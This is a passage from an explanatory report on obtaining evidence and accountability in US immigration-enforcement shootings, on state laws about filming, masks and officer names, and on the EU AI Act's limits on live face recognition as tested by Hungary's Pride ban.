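The county first sent "Touhy" demands, named after a 1951 Supreme Court case. A state must make these requests under federal departments' rules to get official information from their employees for legal proceedings. ICE refused all of the county's requests about Good. On 24 March the county, the state and the investigators sued the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security in Washington. Judge Emmet Sullivan gave the departments until 4 June to answer the demands in writing, according to the Hennepin County Attorney's Office's *Federal court judge orders new schedule* (2026).

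By May the government had obeyed a court order to produce evidence about Good's death for a separate federal criminal case. In the Hennepin County Attorney's Office's *Hennepin County Attorney Mary Moriarty statement on production of evidence* (2026), Moriarty said there was no guarantee that her office would ever see it. The evidence was evidently ready to hand over, which suggests that the obstacle was the government's unwillingness to share it rather than the work of collecting it.

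In July the federal government began sharing evidence with the state, which received body-camera video and hard drives containing statements, and took custody of Good's car. The state gave the US Attorney's Office its own files in return, the Hennepin County Attorney's Office said. Moriarty expected to get "all the evidence", but on 10 September the US Attorney's Office told her that the transfers were on hold indefinitely "in light of challenges with D.C.", according to court filings that ABC News describes. The state still lacked the phones of the officers involved and recordings of key interviews.

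The Justice Department argues that it can choose whether to share evidence, and that the Touhy rules apply only once formal legal proceedings have begun. Minnesota had no open court case when it made its requests. Its prosecutors want the evidence so they can decide whether to start one. They could charge an officer first and demand the evidence afterwards, but a charge based on incomplete evidence might fail, and it would be unfair to an officer whom the missing recordings might help.

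No prosecutor had filed charges over either death by 22 October. Five days later, Pretti's parents held a news conference to ask for the evidence (Keller and Thompson, 2026, *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence*). Moriarty did not seek re-election, and the charging decision became an issue in the race to succeed her (Sledge, 2026, *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti’s Killers Looms*). The delay does not prevent charges, because Minnesota has no time limit for charging a crime that caused a death.

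Good's family has also sued the United States, the officer and other federal officials, according to Law360's *Family Of Renée Good Sues Feds Over Fatal ICE Shooting*. If the suit survives the government's objections, it could produce sworn evidence, and perhaps compensation, without a criminal charge.

### The officer whom prosecutors charged

In the case of Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis, a local police camera contradicted the ICE officer's story of an attack with a broom and a shovel. That case went further, and state prosecutors accuse the officer, Christian Castro, of firing through the front door of an occupied house, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

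On 18 May, prosecutors charged the ICE agent with four counts of second-degree assault and one of falsely reporting a crime (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison praises charges against ICE agent*, 2026). Federal evidence began to arrive about two months later.

| | Renee Good | Alex Pretti | Julio Sosa-Celis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the shooting | Death | Death | Leg wound |
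| Main public footage | Clips by bystanders and the officer | Clips by bystanders | A local police camera |
| State charges | None by 22 October | None by 22 October | Assault and false reporting, May 2026 |
| Federal charges | None by 22 October | None by 22 October | False statements, September 2026 |

Even after charging Castro, Minnesota prosecutors struggled to get him to court. Officers arrested him in Texas on 29 May, but Governor Greg Abbott refused to sign the warrant to send him to Minnesota, and a Texas jail released him in August. The Department of Homeland Security called Minnesota's case "unlawful and nothing more than a political stunt". Castro returned to Minnesota only after federal prosecutors had also indicted him on six counts of making false statements, according to ABC News' *ICE officer pleads not guilty to charges he lied to the FBI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty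 to the federal charges, and no court has yet decided either case.

The federal case was the Justice Department's first against a federal officer over the Minnesota operation. It charges Castro with lying about the shooting, not with firing the shot. In an email obtained by ProPublica, a prosecutor on the case, Matthew Evans, wrote that his superiors had limited the charges over his "strongest objections". *ICE officer pleads not guilty to lying about shooting* (Gonzalez and Richer, 2026) reports that the department has since fired Evans and is investigating him. It also cites a source who said that a civil rights investigation of Castro was continuing and could lead to further charges.

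The state charges also matter because the president cannot pardon a conviction under state law. However, a federal officer can ask to have a state case moved to federal court. The Hennepin County Attorney's Office says the county would still prosecute the case under Minnesota law, but the officer could claim immunity there. The Constitution protects federal officers from state prosecution when federal law authorised what they did and they did no more than was necessary and proper. Another ICE agent, whom the county accuses of pointing a gun at a driver on a highway, asked for such a move in June, according to *ICE agent charged in Hennepin County wants case moved to federal court* (Thompson, 2026).

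AI played no part in the charges against Castro. The decisive recording belonged to a body that was willing to give it to state investigators. A better tool for analysing the clips of Good and Pretti would not supply the interviews the federal government is withholding.

### Pressure on app stores

Governments can also make evidence harder to collect. ICEBlock, a phone app that Joshua Aaron launched in April 2025, let people report immigration agents within five miles of them. Apple removed the app on 2 October 2025 after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded its removal, which she publicly confirmed. People who already had the app could keep using it, but new users couldn't install it. Apple and Google removed several similar apps around the same time.

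Officials said the apps put agents in danger. A week earlier a gunman had fired on an ICE office in Dallas, hitting detainees, and the FBI said he had searched for apps that track agents. An app that shows agents' locations in real time could help someone plan an ambush. It can also help people avoid a lawful arrest, which the government has reason to dislike, but that alone doesn't justify suppressing the app.

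The safety argument was much weaker for Eyes Up, which Apple also removed. The app was more an archive of evidence than a warning system. It collected videos of immigration raids for later use, perhaps in court, and its operators reviewed clips before publishing them.

Aaron sued federal officials in December 2025, and the maker of Eyes Up and the organiser of a Facebook group that Meta had taken down filed a separate suit together. Both suits relied on a principle that the US Supreme Court restated in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024): officials may try to persuade a company to stop carrying someone's speech, but they may not coerce it. Persuasion is hard to distinguish from coercion. Apple can remove an app for its own reasons, so the plaintiffs have to show that the government's threats caused the removal.

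A judge found that the government had probably crossed that line with Eyes Up, and AppleInsider later reported that the administration had backed down. But a ruling against officials does not oblige Apple to restore an app. Developers can avoid the problem by publishing a website, which doesn't need an app store's approval.

### The right to film

Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have recognised a First Amendment right to film police working in public. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it, and the appeals court that covers Minnesota has been less definite than others. The right does not include obstructing an officer, and disputes are usually about what counts as obstruction, such as how close a person may stand or whether they may follow an agent's car.

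Some officials have treated filming as a threat. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, described violence against agents as including "videotaping" them on operations. A 2022 Arizona law made it a crime to keep filming police from within eight feet after a warning. A federal judge blocked it, partly because the state already had laws against interfering with officers and this one singled out people with cameras.

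A federal civil rights statute lets people sue state and local officers for damages, but it does not cover federal agents acting under federal law. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let a man sue a Border Patrol agent for retaliating against his speech, and said that Congress was better placed to create such a claim. A federal agent who knocks away a phone therefore has little reason to fear paying damages personally. In December 2025, Illinois passed a law that lets people sue over constitutional violations during civil immigration enforcement, and within weeks the Justice Department sued to block it.

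Courts can instead order agents to change their behaviour, but these orders are fragile. In Chicago in November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis restricted the force that immigration agents could use against journalists and protesters. She relied heavily on footage, including body-camera video. Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol commander, had said a rock hit him before he threw tear gas, but later admitted this was untrue. An appeals court suspended her order within two weeks, calling it too broad.

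The Chicago footage also showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report on an encounter from a short description and some pictures. Ellis and the lawyers found this by watching the video, and she noted that it further undermined the reports' credibility.

The ACLU of Minnesota sued over agents' use of pepper spray and other force against protesters and observers. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2026, according to *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed* (O'Neal, 2026).

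### Laws on masks and names

In September 2025, California passed two laws to make law enforcement officers easier to identify. One barred most officers from covering their faces on duty, with exceptions such as undercover work and medical masks. The other required them to display their agency and a name or badge number. The Justice Department sued, arguing that a state cannot regulate how federal agents do their jobs and that unmasked agents would face harassment.

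In February 2026 Judge Christina Snyder blocked the mask ban for federal agents on the narrower ground that it exempted California's state police, and so treated federal officers worse than comparable state ones. She let the identification requirement stand at that stage. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the mask law, then proposed covering state police too. That would fix the discrimination but would not settle whether a state may set such rules for federal officers at all.

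The identification rule is the more useful of the two for accountability, because a badge number is enough to file a complaint. The rule works only if the agency accepts the complaint and lets an independent body check its roster.

Other legislators want to punish people who publish officers' names. In June 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill that would make it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to publish a federal officer's name with the intent to obstruct a criminal investigation or immigration operation. Federal law already prohibits publishing home addresses, phone numbers and similar details in order to threaten an officer or incite violence, but it does not cover a name alone.

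Supporters of the bill can cite real incidents. In September 2025 a grand jury indicted three women accused of following an ICE agent home from work in Los Angeles, livestreaming the journey and posting the agent's address. Agents' families, who have done nothing they need to answer for, live at those addresses too.

But that case was about an address, and prosecutors could bring it without the new bill. The intent requirement would probably protect a newspaper that names an officer after a shooting. But a volunteer who names an agent while the agent's unit is still making arrests nearby might struggle to prove that accountability was the only aim, and would face the cost of a defence even if a jury believed them. A law limited to home addresses and threats would protect officers' families without making officers anonymous when they act in their official role.

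### The EU's limits on live face recognition

The European Union's AI Act, which member states and the European Parliament passed in 2024, bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

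A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Each use then needs approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if approval is refused. Police must also assess the effect on people's rights and tell the market surveillance and data protection authorities about each use.

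These rules address many of the criticisms in *Bridges*, because they limit whom police may look for and require someone other than the police to approve the search. They do less to help outsiders check what police do. Police must register their systems in a section of an EU database that only the European Commission and national authorities can read. Journalists would see national totals in annual reports, but not which cameras a force used or whom it was looking for. The Act also does not apply to systems used only for national security.

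Searching recorded footage afterwards comes under looser rules for "high-risk" systems, and those are not yet in force.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on live face recognition by police, with its exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Penalties, and the duty to appoint national enforcers | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk rules, including those for later searches | 2 December 2027, under a postponement agreed in May 2026 |

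The Act also restricts some of civil society's methods. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. A web-wide face search engine may therefore be illegal in Europe whether it serves police or activists. A gallery of official photographs released by a city would be easier to defend.

### Hungary's Pride ban

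Hungary tested these limits almost at once. In March 2025 its parliament let police ban events that broke the country's law against showing homosexuality to children, which in practice meant Pride marches. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use face recognition to identify them.

The government had announced what it was doing, so outsiders had nothing to uncover. Digital rights groups could only explain why they thought it illegal. Attending a march is far less serious than the crimes for which the AI Act allows live searches. The ban on live searches also covers searches made after a short delay, but police could film the crowd and search the pictures days later, which the ban does not cover. Whether the ban applied therefore depended on how quickly police ran the search, and marchers had no way of knowing that.

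Enforcement was also missing. When Budapest's Pride march took place on 28 June 2025, the ban on live face recognition had been in effect for almost five months, but the penalties would not take effect for another five weeks. The European Commission said it was examining the Hungarian law but had opened no case over the face recognition provisions by the day of the march.

More than 100,000 people marched anyway, after the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event that needed no police permission. In July police said they would not fine participants because the mayor's statements could have misled them about whether the march was legal. The size of the crowd must also have made fines unattractive. Software can match 100,000 faces quickly, but officials would still have had to issue the fines and deal with the appeals.

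Prosecutors charged Mayor Karácsony in January 2026 with organising a banned assembly and asked a court to fine him. He had announced the march publicly, so they did not need face recognition to identify him.

Exposure led officials to retreat in Belgrade and Illinois, but not in Hungary. Belgrade's residents found cameras that the government had not listed, and search logs in Illinois showed a breach of a law that a state official was ready to enforce. In Hungary, the government had written the practice into law, and no regulator intervened before the march. The government that passed the law lost power in the April 2026 election, mainly because of corruption and the economy.
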